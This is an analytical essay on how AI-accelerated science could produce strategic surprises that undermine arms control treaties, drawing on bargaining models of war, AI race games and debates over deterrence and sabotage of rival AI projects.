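# AI-driven technological surprise, strategic stability and the future of arms control treaties

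## What arms control depends on, and why surprise threatens it

Arms control means agreements between states to limit weapons or their testing, deployment or use, whether or not the states trust each other. From the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, negotiated limits on nuclear tests, missile defences and long-range missiles. Larger groups of states have banned chemical and biological weapons. All these treaties rest on forecasts of which weapons will exist during the treaty's life, what each side will be able to observe, and how the balance of power will move. Some researchers and officials now argue that artificial intelligence will speed up science so much that such forecasts go wrong faster than diplomats can replace them. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, refers to "a century of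 military science occurring every decade".

### What the treaties are for

Rivals sign treaties because even enemies share some interests. In *The Future of Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, argued that both sides can lose from military preparations, so both can gain from a bargain about them. Such a bargain need not reduce the number of weapons. In a book published the same year, which the Stimson Center quotes, Schelling and Morton Halperin gave arms control three objectives: avoiding a war that neither side wants, holding down the costs and risks of competition, and limiting the violence if war comes.

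Governments do not always sign for those reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that the agreements that succeeded served several purposes at once. If that is right, a treaty depends on a coalition of supporters with different aims, and a technical change that stops it from serving one member's aim may be enough to make it fail.

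A treaty caps the number of weapons and gives warning of cheating. It also makes the rival predictable, so planners don't have to build for the worst case they can imagine. The *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* of 1990 listed the aims as "strategic stability, transparency and predictability".

### Stability and verification

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first in a crisis (crisis stability) or by racing to build more weapons (arms race stability). Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* describes a period when this condition was missing. In the 1950s American bombers were vulnerable to a surprise attack, and as a stopgap Washington planned to strike at the first sign that Moscow was preparing to attack. Soviet forces were vulnerable too, and in the 1960s Moscow developed its own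 pre-emptive doctrine. Each side had a reason to strike first because the other did, a motive Schelling called "the fear of being a poor second for not going first".

A second-strike force removes most of that motive. It consists of nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack and could retaliate, above all missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. The standard example is American missile submarines, whose missiles account for over two-thirds of the country's deployed warheads, according to Wolfe's (2026) testimony to Congress for the US Navy. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025) quotes the Pentagon's 2018 judgement that submarines on patrol are "at present, virtually undetectable". In the same passage, the Pentagon promises to hedge against advances in submarine hunting, so it does not assume that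 they will stay that way.

When both sides have such a force, each can destroy the other's society whatever the other does first, so neither gains from haste. Kurita describes the later US-Soviet treaties as attempts to institutionalise this arrangement. By its logic, defences that could stop a retaliatory strike were dangerous, so the two governments limited them in 1972. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* says this idea was arguably the intellectual basis of the 1972 agreements, but notes that the United States pursued nuclear coercion alongside stability. Nuclear stability also does not guarantee peace below the nuclear level, and Kurita's main concern is that a state safe from nuclear attack may feel freer to start a smaller war.

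Verification means judging whether a party complies with a treaty, using collected facts and the treaty's text. Under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, inspectors could choose a deployed missile at short notice and check that it carried no more warheads than the other side had declared. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) explains that no treaty is perfectly verifiable. The United States has instead sought confidence that it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset them. To meet this standard, detection and response together must take less time than the violator needs to benefit from the violation.

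States do much of the detecting with national technical means, which are their own monitoring tools, such as satellites and seismic sensors, that work without entering the other side's territory. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of the 1960s depended on the ability of these tools to locate nuclear explosions. It did not ban underground tests, partly because the two sides could not agree how many inspections that would require. Technical progress has threatened treaties, but better sensors have also made them possible. The treaties never defined "national technical means", and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, complained in 1985 that this could cause misunderstanding and friction. The lack of a definition also meant that states could launch better satellites without amending the treaties.

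Breakout is a rapid move from compliance to a militarily important violation or advantage before others can respond. The term is most familiar from discussions of Iran's nuclear program. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal would have kept Iran at least a year away from producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In May 2025, long after those limits had been abandoned, US military intelligence estimated the time at "probably less than one week". Both estimates cover only the uranium, and a finished weapon would take longer. Still, a year gives inspectors time to report a violation and governments time to act, while a week leaves very little time for either.

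### Strategic technological surprise

The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, has published a framework for the kind of event that could upset these arrangements. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) defines a strategic technological surprise as a development that "significantly and unexpectedly invalidate[s] core planning assumptions", changes a strategic domain and so requires a major response. The development must surprise policymakers, not only scientists. Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that requiring a major response makes the label partly discretionary, because a government can turn an event into a strategic surprise by reacting strongly to it.

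Their framework has six kinds, and a real case may belong to several.

| Kind | What decision makers fail to foresee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | A discovery that overturns accepted science | Prions, infectious agents without DNA or RNA, which forced changes in food and blood safety |
| Timing | The date at which a known possibility arrives | The first Soviet atomic bomb, in August 1949, at least five years ahead of intelligence estimates |
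| Novel use | An application the designers never intended | Hobby drones that spot artillery targets and drop grenades in Ukraine |
| Diffusion | The speed and scale of adoption | Smartphones and large language models |
| Later effects | Consequences that appear long afterwards | The printing press, which eventually overturned power structures |
| Compounding | Effects that depend on other technologies arriving | The internet, which reached the public through personal computers and smartphones |

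Most of these examples are civilian, but the timing and novel-use rows matter most for arms control. If a weapon arrives five years early, everyone has five fewer years to prepare for it. Novel use is hard to restrict because it often involves dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and no government is going to ban the camera drone. Langan Riekhof and Lin think that emergence is now a less likely source of surprise, because so much research is public, and that unplanned applications and slow systemic effects are the greater risk. In defence, they expect frequent small surprises that add up rather than a single wonder weapon.

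Some versions of the argument call surprise "continuous", which adds a claim about how often surprises come. After an isolated shock, there is a settled period in which rules can catch up. If surprises come often enough, there is no such period, and each new rule is out of date when it takes effect. Catching up is slow even in good conditions. Presidents Obama and Medvedev agreed to negotiate a successor to START in April 2009, and New START entered into force 22 months later, in February 2011, even though the negotiators had an older treaty to copy from and both teams included former inspectors. A treaty on an unfamiliar technology, between states with no such experience, would presumably take longer.

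It is unclear whether surprises are becoming that frequent. Langan Riekhof and Lin expect them to, but they argue from historical cases and from the way one technology contributes to the next, and they give no count of surprises per decade.

### Three ways a treaty becomes obsolete

In a scope failure, the treaty's text does not cover a new weapon. UNIDIR's *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, reprints 16 principles of verification from 1988. The last requires an adequate regime to cover all relevant weapons, facilities and activities, but nobody can list a weapon that does not exist yet. Wording can also cause problems without any new technology. The 2002 Moscow Treaty capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 2,200 but contained no agreed definition of which warheads counted. Each government declared its own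 number, and neither could check the other's.

A verification failure occurs when the agreed methods can no longer detect what matters. Mobile missiles came close to causing one. The United States was unsure how many the Soviet Union had built before START and feared that some would stay hidden. The negotiators responded with continuous monitoring at the plants that assembled the missiles.

The third possibility, a bargain failure, occurs when the balance of power behind a treaty shifts and one side no longer gains from it. This can happen even if the treaty's definitions still cover the relevant weapons and inspectors can still verify compliance. Suppose two states agree on equal numbers of missiles, and one then invents a defence that stops most of the other's. Both still comply fully, but the treaty is now a bad deal for the state without the defence. Amending a definition or building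 a better sensor can fix the other kinds of failure, but this one requires a new political deal.

### The claim as a chain

The argument that AI-driven surprise will undo arms control depends on five claims: AI speeds up science; some of the results matter militarily; rivals cannot see them coming; treaties then fail in their scope, their verification or their underlying bargain; and fear and arms racing follow. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the whole argument can be unlikely even if each step is likely. If each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, all five would be true only about one time in three.

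It would count against the first link if measures of discovery stayed flat. It would also count against it if discovery sped up only in fields like mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and not in work that needs a laboratory, a ship or a test range.

The second link would fail if faster science did not reach arsenals, or if countermeasures arrived as quickly as the weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives reasons to expect some of this. Turning an invention into military power depends less on technical leadership than on strategy, doctrine and organisation. For instance, finding a mobile missile launcher is of limited use if it moves before the strike arrives.

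Langan Riekhof and Lin supply good evidence against the third link. They write that academic papers, patents and commercial activity give "ample early warning" of new technologies. Their case study is R1, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. It shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, who had followed China's work through its publications. Officials had too little contact with those researchers, and China watchers had not imagined that Chinese engineers would get round a shortage of advanced chips by tailoring software to the hardware they had. If most surprises are like this one, the remedy is to read more and talk to more people, which is far easier than rewriting treaties. The link would be much stronger if AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre with little for outsiders to observe, which Pruet and colleagues list as an open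 question.

Treaty histories can test the fourth link. It is weaker wherever a treaty's broad wording already covered the new weapon, the parties amended the text in time, or the treaty simply stayed in force despite the surprise.

The Soviet bomb of 1949 supports the link between fear and racing, since it was one of several influences that pushed the United States towards the far more powerful thermonuclear weapon. The Moscow Treaty is evidence against the link. It had no verification provisions, and Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, told the Senate that none were needed because both sides intended to reduce their forces anyway. States that met a surprise, or lost a treaty, and did not build more weapons would also count against it. One place to look for them is among states that are confident in their second-strike forces. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*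 argues that the more confidence a nuclear state has in that force, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear systems. The same reasoning might apply to other technical shocks, provided they leave that confidence intact.

### The rival explanation

Arms control may be declining for ordinary political reasons. Relations sour, a new government dislikes its predecessor's deal, or one party cheats and the other walks out. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and one could explain its lack of a successor without mentioning AI.

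The Iran deal is a clear example of the political sequence. President Trump announced the American withdrawal in May 2018. From July 2019 international inspectors verified that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits, and in February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring that the deal required. Political decisions, rather than a scientific surprise, broke the agreement, but technical learning then made it harder to restore. Iranian engineers gained knowledge from running more advanced centrifuges, and US officials concluded that a return to the old limits would no longer restore the one-year margin.

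The Congressional Research Service describes the final judgement of compliance as essentially political, and notes that assumptions about cheating have changed with the political climate. In the 1980s Reagan's officials demanded a stricter standard of verification than their predecessors, and two decades later the Bush administration was content with a treaty that nobody could verify. A government that already wants to leave a treaty can also cite a new weapon as its reason, so official explanations are poor evidence of why governments leave treaties.

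The two accounts make different predictions. If politics is the main cause, treaties should collapse when relations worsen, even if the technology has not changed, and should survive technical shocks while relations are good. If surprise is the main cause, treaties should fail first in the fields where science advances fastest, including between states on decent terms.

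## Theory: why fast and unpredictable shifts in power break agreements

War and arms racing are expensive, so two rivals who could foresee the outcome should both prefer a deal that gives each about what fighting would have given, without the expense. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two obstacles that can keep rational governments from such a deal. They may disagree about who would win, because each has secrets and a reason to bluff. Even if they agree about everything, the deal may fail because no court or police force can enforce it. This second obstacle is called the commitment problem. A bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will be stronger later and cannot credibly promise to honour it. Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism behind preventive wars, which aim to stop a rival from growing stronger, and pre-emptive attacks, which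 aim to strike first.

### A two-period model

Two states divide a prize, such as territory, influence or security, worth 1 in each of two periods. The rising state would win a war with probability p1 if they fought now, and with a higher probability, p2, if they fought later. The winner of a war fought now takes the whole prize in both periods. War reduces the declining state's gains by c per period. The declining state values the future less than the present, so it multiplies second-period gains by a discount factor d, which is below 1.

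If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 1 − p1 − c in each period, which comes to (1 − p1 − c)(1 + d) in all. If it waits, the rising state will offer it only as much in the second period as it could get by fighting then, which is 1 − p2 − c. To make waiting attractive the rising state can be generous in the first period, but it can't give away more than the whole prize. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + d(1 − p2 − c) to the declining state. It attacks when war is worth more than that, and the comparison simplifies to

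d(p2 − p1) > p1 + c

The left side is what the declining state loses by waiting. The right side is the most the rising state can give it now, beyond what the declining state could take by force.

With d = 0.9, p1 = 0.3 and c = 0.1, the right side is 0.4. If the rising state's chance of winning (p2) will climb to 0.5, the left side is 0.18 and peace is possible. If it will climb to 0.8, the left side is 0.45 and the declining state attacks. The declining state attacks whenever p2 is above about 0.74.

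The war at p2 = 0.8 is wasteful because both states would do better under a peace deal that bound the rising state. The declining state attacks because war is worth 1.14 to it and the best available peace is worth 1.09. If the rising state could bind itself to leave the declining state 0.2 of the later prize, instead of the 0.1 it will be able to force on it, peace would be worth 1.18 to the declining state. The rising state would still get 0.72, compared with 0.57 from war, even before subtracting its own losses. But the declining state cannot rely on this promise, because by the second period the rising state will be strong enough to break it.

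Even in the peaceful case, where p2 is 0.5, the rising state must let its rival have at least 78 percent of the first-period prize. If the two split the prize 70 to 30, in line with today's balance of power, the declining state would attack once it expected p2 to pass about 0.41. A treaty of equal limits contains no such early concession, so it may break over much smaller shifts than the inequality suggests. If "attack" means only leaving the treaty and building weapons, the cost c is far lower than the cost of a war, which lowers the threshold further.

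The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. In a six-period version of the game, where a war settles all the periods that remain, attacking at once is worth 2.81 to the declining state. If its rival's chance of winning jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 after the first period, peace is worth at most 1.37 and war follows. If the same rise comes in five steps of 0.1, peace can be worth up to 2.84, just enough to prevent the war. During a slow rise, the declining state can still fight with decent odds in the next period, so the rising state has to keep offering it good terms. After a sudden jump, the declining state can no longer do that, so the rising state has to make any concessions beforehand.

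### When p2 is uncertain, or the two sides disagree about it

In this model, a declining state that cares only about averages responds to the average p2 it expects, so uncertainty about p2 does not by itself cause an attack. If a rival's research will lead to a p2 of either 0.5 or 0.8, the declining state in the two-period game attacks only if it thinks 0.8 is more than about 81 percent likely. A government that fears for its survival may consider more than the average, and would presumably attack at a lower probability.

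A shift in power that nobody expects cannot cause a preventive war, because nobody attacks to stop something they have not imagined. This is a problem for the simplest version of the surprise argument. Surprises break agreements after they happen. They cause fear in advance only if they are frequent enough that governments expect one without knowing what it will be.

Disagreement about p2 is more dangerous than shared uncertainty. If the declining state believes that p2 will be 0.8 when the true figure is 0.5, it attacks unnecessarily. The rising state would like to correct the error, but a state heading for 0.8 would offer the same reassurance. The opposite error makes bargaining fail later. A state that has secretly reached 0.8 will demand 0.9 of the prize, leaving its rival 0.1. The rival refuses because it still thinks the figure is 0.5 and believes it could get 0.4 by fighting.

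Fearon's example of such a disagreement is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately, so the two estimates added up to well over 100%. Japan had better intelligence, and its leaders knew how much their untested army had improved. They could not persuade the Russians by telling them this, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prevent it. A state that had used AI to find a weakness in its rival's defences would face the same problem, because revealing the weakness would allow the rival to fix it.

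New technology can also raise the reward for striking first. In Fearon's model, no peaceful division is self-enforcing if attacking rather than defending raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. With costs of 0.1 each, a 0.65 chance when attacking and a 0.40 chance when defending would be enough. Fearon doubted that this extreme case explains real wars. Even in July 1914, European leaders with strong views about the advantage of attacking did not reason that one side would always want to strike whatever diplomats agreed. First-strike advantages more plausibly make other disputes harder to settle, by shrinking the set of deals that both sides would keep. Fearon also found that a technology that makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, without favouring the attacker, can counterintuitively make war less attractive to states that care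 mainly about survival.

### How long can a treaty escape surprise?

Suppose that treaty-breaking surprises occur at random, on average once every 20 years. The probability that none occurs during a treaty lasting T years is e^(−rT), where r is the average number of surprises per year. For a 10-year treaty, that probability is about 61 percent. If surprises were ten times as frequent, it would be under 1 percent. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the actual rate.

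| Average gap between surprises | No surprise in 22 months | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 91% | 78% | 61% |
| 10 years | 83% | 61% | 37% |
| 5 years | 69% | 37% | 14% |
| 2 years | 40% | 8% | 0.7% |

A treaty in the bottom row that took 22 months, as New START did, would have a 60 percent chance of being out of date before it took effect.

The formula assumes that surprises are independent, but they probably are not. One technology often makes the next possible, so surprises may come in clusters, which would be good for treaties. If surprises still average one every two years but arrive five at a time, a cluster comes only once a decade on average, and the chance that none comes during a 10-year treaty is 37 percent.

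A constant rate of surprises is also doubtful, especially if AI is improving. If the rate starts at one surprise every 20 years and doubles every five years, the 10-year treaty's chance of surviving is 34 percent, compared with 61 percent at a constant rate, and two-thirds of the expected surprises come in its second half. That favours short treaties with options to renew, although each renewal gives domestic opponents another chance to end the treaty.

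This result depends mostly on the assumption that every such surprise ends the treaty. If the parties could repair the treaty after four out of five surprises, by amending the text or adding an inspection, a tenfold increase in surprises would have the effect of a twofold one, and the 10-year treaty would have a 37 percent chance of surviving. Ten times as much science also does not necessarily produce ten times as many treaty-breaking weapons, because most discoveries have nothing to do with any treaty.

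### What inspectors must see and what states must hide

Repairing a treaty usually means inspecting something new, and inspection carries its own security risk. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. It has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that a rival could use the information against it. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, a deal is possible only if the least that inspectors need to see is less than the most that the inspected state can safely show. Some weapons easily meet this condition. For example, an inspector who counts the warheads on a missile learns very little about how to defeat it.

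Rapid change probably narrows the gap from both ends. When nobody knows which weapon will matter next, inspectors would want access to laboratories and computers as well as a count of existing weapons. The inspected state also has more to fear from inspections if its rival can quickly use what it learns to build a countermeasure. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is an especially bad case because its civilian and military uses are so entangled that monitoring would intrude on economic secrets as well as military ones. Their argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND, an American policy research organisation.

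Fast technological change could also make some inspections easier, because secrets lose their value sooner. A design that will be obsolete in two years is less dangerous to reveal than one that will be in service for thirty, so states might be willing to let inspectors see older systems that they once guarded. This would help inspectors monitor those systems, but not the newer weapons that cause the surprise.

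### Races for a decisive technology

Several models cover races between rivals to reach a powerful technology first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes two states competing to build something like a new biological weapon or an advanced AI system. Each state gives up some of its research capability for safety, and what remains is its performance in the race. The winner uses the technology, and the less safety it chose, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both sides equally. Each state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe victory somewhere in between, with a lower value the more hostile the two states are.

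Much depends on decisiveness, which in the model means how far a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, luck matters so much that cutting corners on safety helps little, so both states stay careful. The smallest lead can settle the race when decisiveness is high. At the extreme, with each side's capability public and enmity at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, a leader who is 0.9 units ahead can maintain full safety. A leader only 0.09 units ahead chooses a tenth of full safety, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster.

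Openness can therefore either reduce or increase risk. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but may race to the bottom when they learn that they are close. In one set of parameters that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6, and riskier above that. It is never riskier for states to be ignorant of all capabilities, including their own, than for each to know only its own.

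In this model, unpredictable research has a calming effect. Low decisiveness corresponds to research whose results nobody can foresee, where spending more may achieve nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of early work on the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. As the uncertainty shrank, the US government spent heavily and imposed secrecy. An AI that made research both faster and more predictable would therefore be worse than one that produced discoveries at random.

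Their historical cases fit the model unevenly. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rapidly built up its own missile force, then discovered in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. This is a good example of hidden capabilities causing a race, but the danger was a larger arsenal, while the model is about accidents during development.

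*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), uses a simpler game. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Two identical countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and one of them is certain to reach AGI first. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, which stands for accidents, misuse or war.

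Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2, and a cautious country has a one-in-four chance of beating a hasty one. If either country rushes, both lose 1. Each country then gets 6 when both are cautious and 5 when both rush. A country that rushes alone gets 7 and leaves the other with 3, so both rush and end up worse off, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared loss is 3 instead, rushing alone brings only 5, and mutual caution becomes stable. Mutual rushing is also stable, at 3 each, because a country that stays cautious alone gets 1. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the advantage from rushing alone, before subtracting the shared loss, exceeds that loss. When the loss is larger, the countries have a problem of trust, which verification can help to solve.

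Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier when arrival in any one round is unlikely, because the ordinary benefits of restraint have time to accumulate and each side can punish the other for cheating. Suppose each country sticks to one policy until the end, with the numbers above and a shared loss of 1. If the chance of arrival is 50 percent per round, caution must bring at least 1 more per round than rushing alone. At 10 percent, 0.11 more is enough. Expecting a breakthrough soon therefore damages cooperation even before anything has been discovered.

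The study assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards, that AGI will certainly arrive, and that being second brings no special advantage. It lists all three as simplifications. A country that could copy the winner cheaply would have much less reason to rush.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, models a rivalry in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Root finds that adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes things worse, and that only accumulating shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repeated play can help. Both are competent models of the same rivalry, so their disagreement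 suggests that the results depend heavily on how each model is set up.

### Preventive attack and the threat of sabotage

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios to assess whether states would go to war over AGI. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

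Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, sets out the four variables in their framework: the expected shift in power, how well a preventive strategy would work, how much the state using it would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The two-period model includes the first and third, and fixes the other two by assuming that war always settles the matter and that the stronger side always exploits its strength. Both assumptions make war look more attractive than it often is. For example, a strike on data centres might delay a rival by a year and leave it angrier.

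The model may explain the finding about monopolies. A state that alone has a decisive technology is very strong now, so a rival that is catching up has a low p1. With p1 at 0.05 and the other numbers unchanged, the monopolist attacks if it expects the rival's chance of winning to rise above about 0.22. A state trying to prevent a monopoly usually starts from a weaker position and has less to gain from fighting.

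Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than the technical facts. The published RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first mover. Clark warns that advisers who convince governments that AI will transform the world may help them prepare, but may also make them readier to attack.

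*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the danger could become a source of stability. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability in all strategically important fields. As Delaney restates the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, and will use cyberattacks or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure to prevent it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the nuclear balance, and think it would deter any state from trying to seize dominance.

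Three RAND researchers disputed the sabotage proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), and Mazarr repeats their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026). Without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, so the threat isn't credible. There is no obvious threshold for attacking, and intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. Each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that the nuclear analogy is backwards, because second-strike forces discouraged early strikes, while the sabotage proposal would make them normal practice.

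The objection about thresholds seems the most serious. The proposal works only if states agree, without talking, on how much progress is too much, and the models above show how easily hostile states misread each other's progress. The objection about targets is weaker because the proposal also includes covert operations that degrade an AI model's training. These do not require hundreds of strikes, though they cannot deter anyone if the victim never notices them.

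Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and that many of its advantages will take years to become usable. If so, the six-step game above is a better guide than the sudden jump. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, to monitor each other closely, and to harden and disperse their computing infrastructure. Burdette and Demelash also favour dispersed and hardened data centres, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) centres on resilience. In the two-period model, raising the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.2 keeps the peace even when p2 is 0.8, and this remedy does not require anyone to trust a promise.

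Promises of restraint may still have some effect. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use overwhelming AI power to threaten their existence. This would be very hard if everyone were certain that the power was coming. Penalties for breaking the promise might look large today but be trivial next to the gains from domination, and the people in charge, or their aims, might change once domination was possible. But real adversaries are unsure whether such power is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether it would use it to threaten them in that way. If each of these had a probability of one half, given the ones before it, the probability of the feared outcome would be one in eight. A modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

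### Is speed the danger, or ambiguity?

Patell and Guest treat a rival's uncertainty as helpful, but Sarah Kreps, in the 2025 RAND collection, treats it as the main danger. She argues that states are most likely to miscalculate during the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody can tell how far others have come or what they intend. Her example is the early nuclear era, from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AI developed faster and rivals could watch each other's progress, the dangerous period would be shorter. She also expects AGI to help governments forecast how an opponent will read their actions, so that fewer crises escalate by mistake.

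Brundage, in the same collection, thinks the speed itself is the danger. Competition already leads companies to cut corners. Leading developers now give outsiders only days or weeks to test a new model, whereas some used to hold models back for months, and their safety policies allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do. Brundage expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Governments would have to cope with changes to their economies, domestic politics and security all at once.

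Kreps and Brundage have partly different worries, Kreps about miscalculation and Brundage about accidents and misuse as well as war. But they also disagree about whether a fast race can be transparent. Kreps assumes enough transparency for governments to see test results and the scale of computing, and concedes that a state that opens up while its rival does not may be worse off. The race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues counts against this position, because in it public information does the most harm in a fast, open race between close rivals where a small lead is decisive. The model is more favorable to Kreps when one side is clearly ahead.

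The nuclear example is not clear evidence for Kreps either. Because both sides' forces were vulnerable in the 1950s, each would have had a reason to strike early even with perfect information. On balance, Brundage has the stronger argument about speed, because a fast change leaves less time to compensate the loser, and that compensation keeps the peace in the six-period game. But Kreps is right that simply calling for a slowdown ignores the dangers of a slow, secret race. In his contribution to the collection, James Fearon questions how much the leader would gain, since nuclear retaliation would still limit what it could do.

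### What the models cannot settle

A model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and sometimes that a popular assumption is unnecessary. In this case, an agreement can collapse even if nobody is irrational, aggressive or misinformed. Models cannot show how often the conditions for collapse hold. No intelligence agency can measure p2 in the two-period game, and small changes in it switch the result from peace to war.

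These theories also cannot predict individual wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular crisis ended in fighting is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Findings on arms races are also mixed. In the studies that Emery-Xu and colleagues review, early work linked rapid arming to war. Later work found that most arms races raised the risk of war, but that brief bursts of arming and races involving nuclear build-ups did not.

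Most of these games also treat a state as one person with one aim. But a government can abandon a treaty that still serves the country because it no longer serves the government. None of the models includes that possibility, so a treaty that ends for domestic reasons would not be evidence for or against them.

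## How fast is AI producing scientific surprises?

Forecasts of frequent surprise rest partly on a calculation about research effort and partly on a handful of results, most of them from 2026. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the calculation and concludes that once AI can do the work of human researchers, a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. At that pace, the 22 months it took to negotiate New START and bring it into force would contain about 18 years of progress at the present rate.

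### The century-in-a-decade calculation

The calculation starts with research effort, the amount of skilled thinking that goes into new technology. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could contribute as much. The computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let the population of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year.

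Even this growth would be barely noticeable for a long time. One year before AI research effort matches human effort, it is only 4 percent as large, so it adds about as much as one normal year's growth in human research. When the two are equal, total effort is twice the human effort alone, and a year later it is 26 times the human effort. Flat statistics on discovery are therefore weaker evidence against the forecast than they seem, because the forecast implies that they will stay almost flat until shortly before the explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human researchers within two decades, and could do so well within one.

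Discoveries increase more slowly than research effort because researchers make the easy discoveries first, leaving harder ones, and because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that total effort must grow at least 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling each year.

A simplified calculation shows roughly where such a number comes from. It assumes that progress depends only on the total effort spent so far. A century in which effort grows by 4 percent a year uses about 1,250 times the first year's effort. To fit the same total into ten years of steady growth, effort must grow about 850-fold over the decade. The required growth is higher if researchers duplicate each other's work. If doubling the number of researchers increased their output by only about 40 percent, effort would have to grow about 25,000-fold.

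Even the conservative scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* passes these thresholds easily. In that scenario, training runs stop growing when AI matches human researchers, and AI does not accelerate its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which the model converts into more than 300 years of progress. (A later passage gives ten billion-fold, which does not match the paper's own table.)

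The arithmetic is fairly robust, but the inputs are less certain. The result depends on growth trends continuing until AI matches human researchers, and some of those trends are poorly known. For example, a footnote in the paper gives a 90 percent interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year for recent growth in the computing used to train leading models.

The calculation also treats thinking as a substitute for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment by raising the required growth in effort another tenfold, to 10,000-fold. But a multiplier may be the wrong correction. If experiments that nobody can speed up take a tenth of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project at most ten times faster, or at most twice as fast if they take half.

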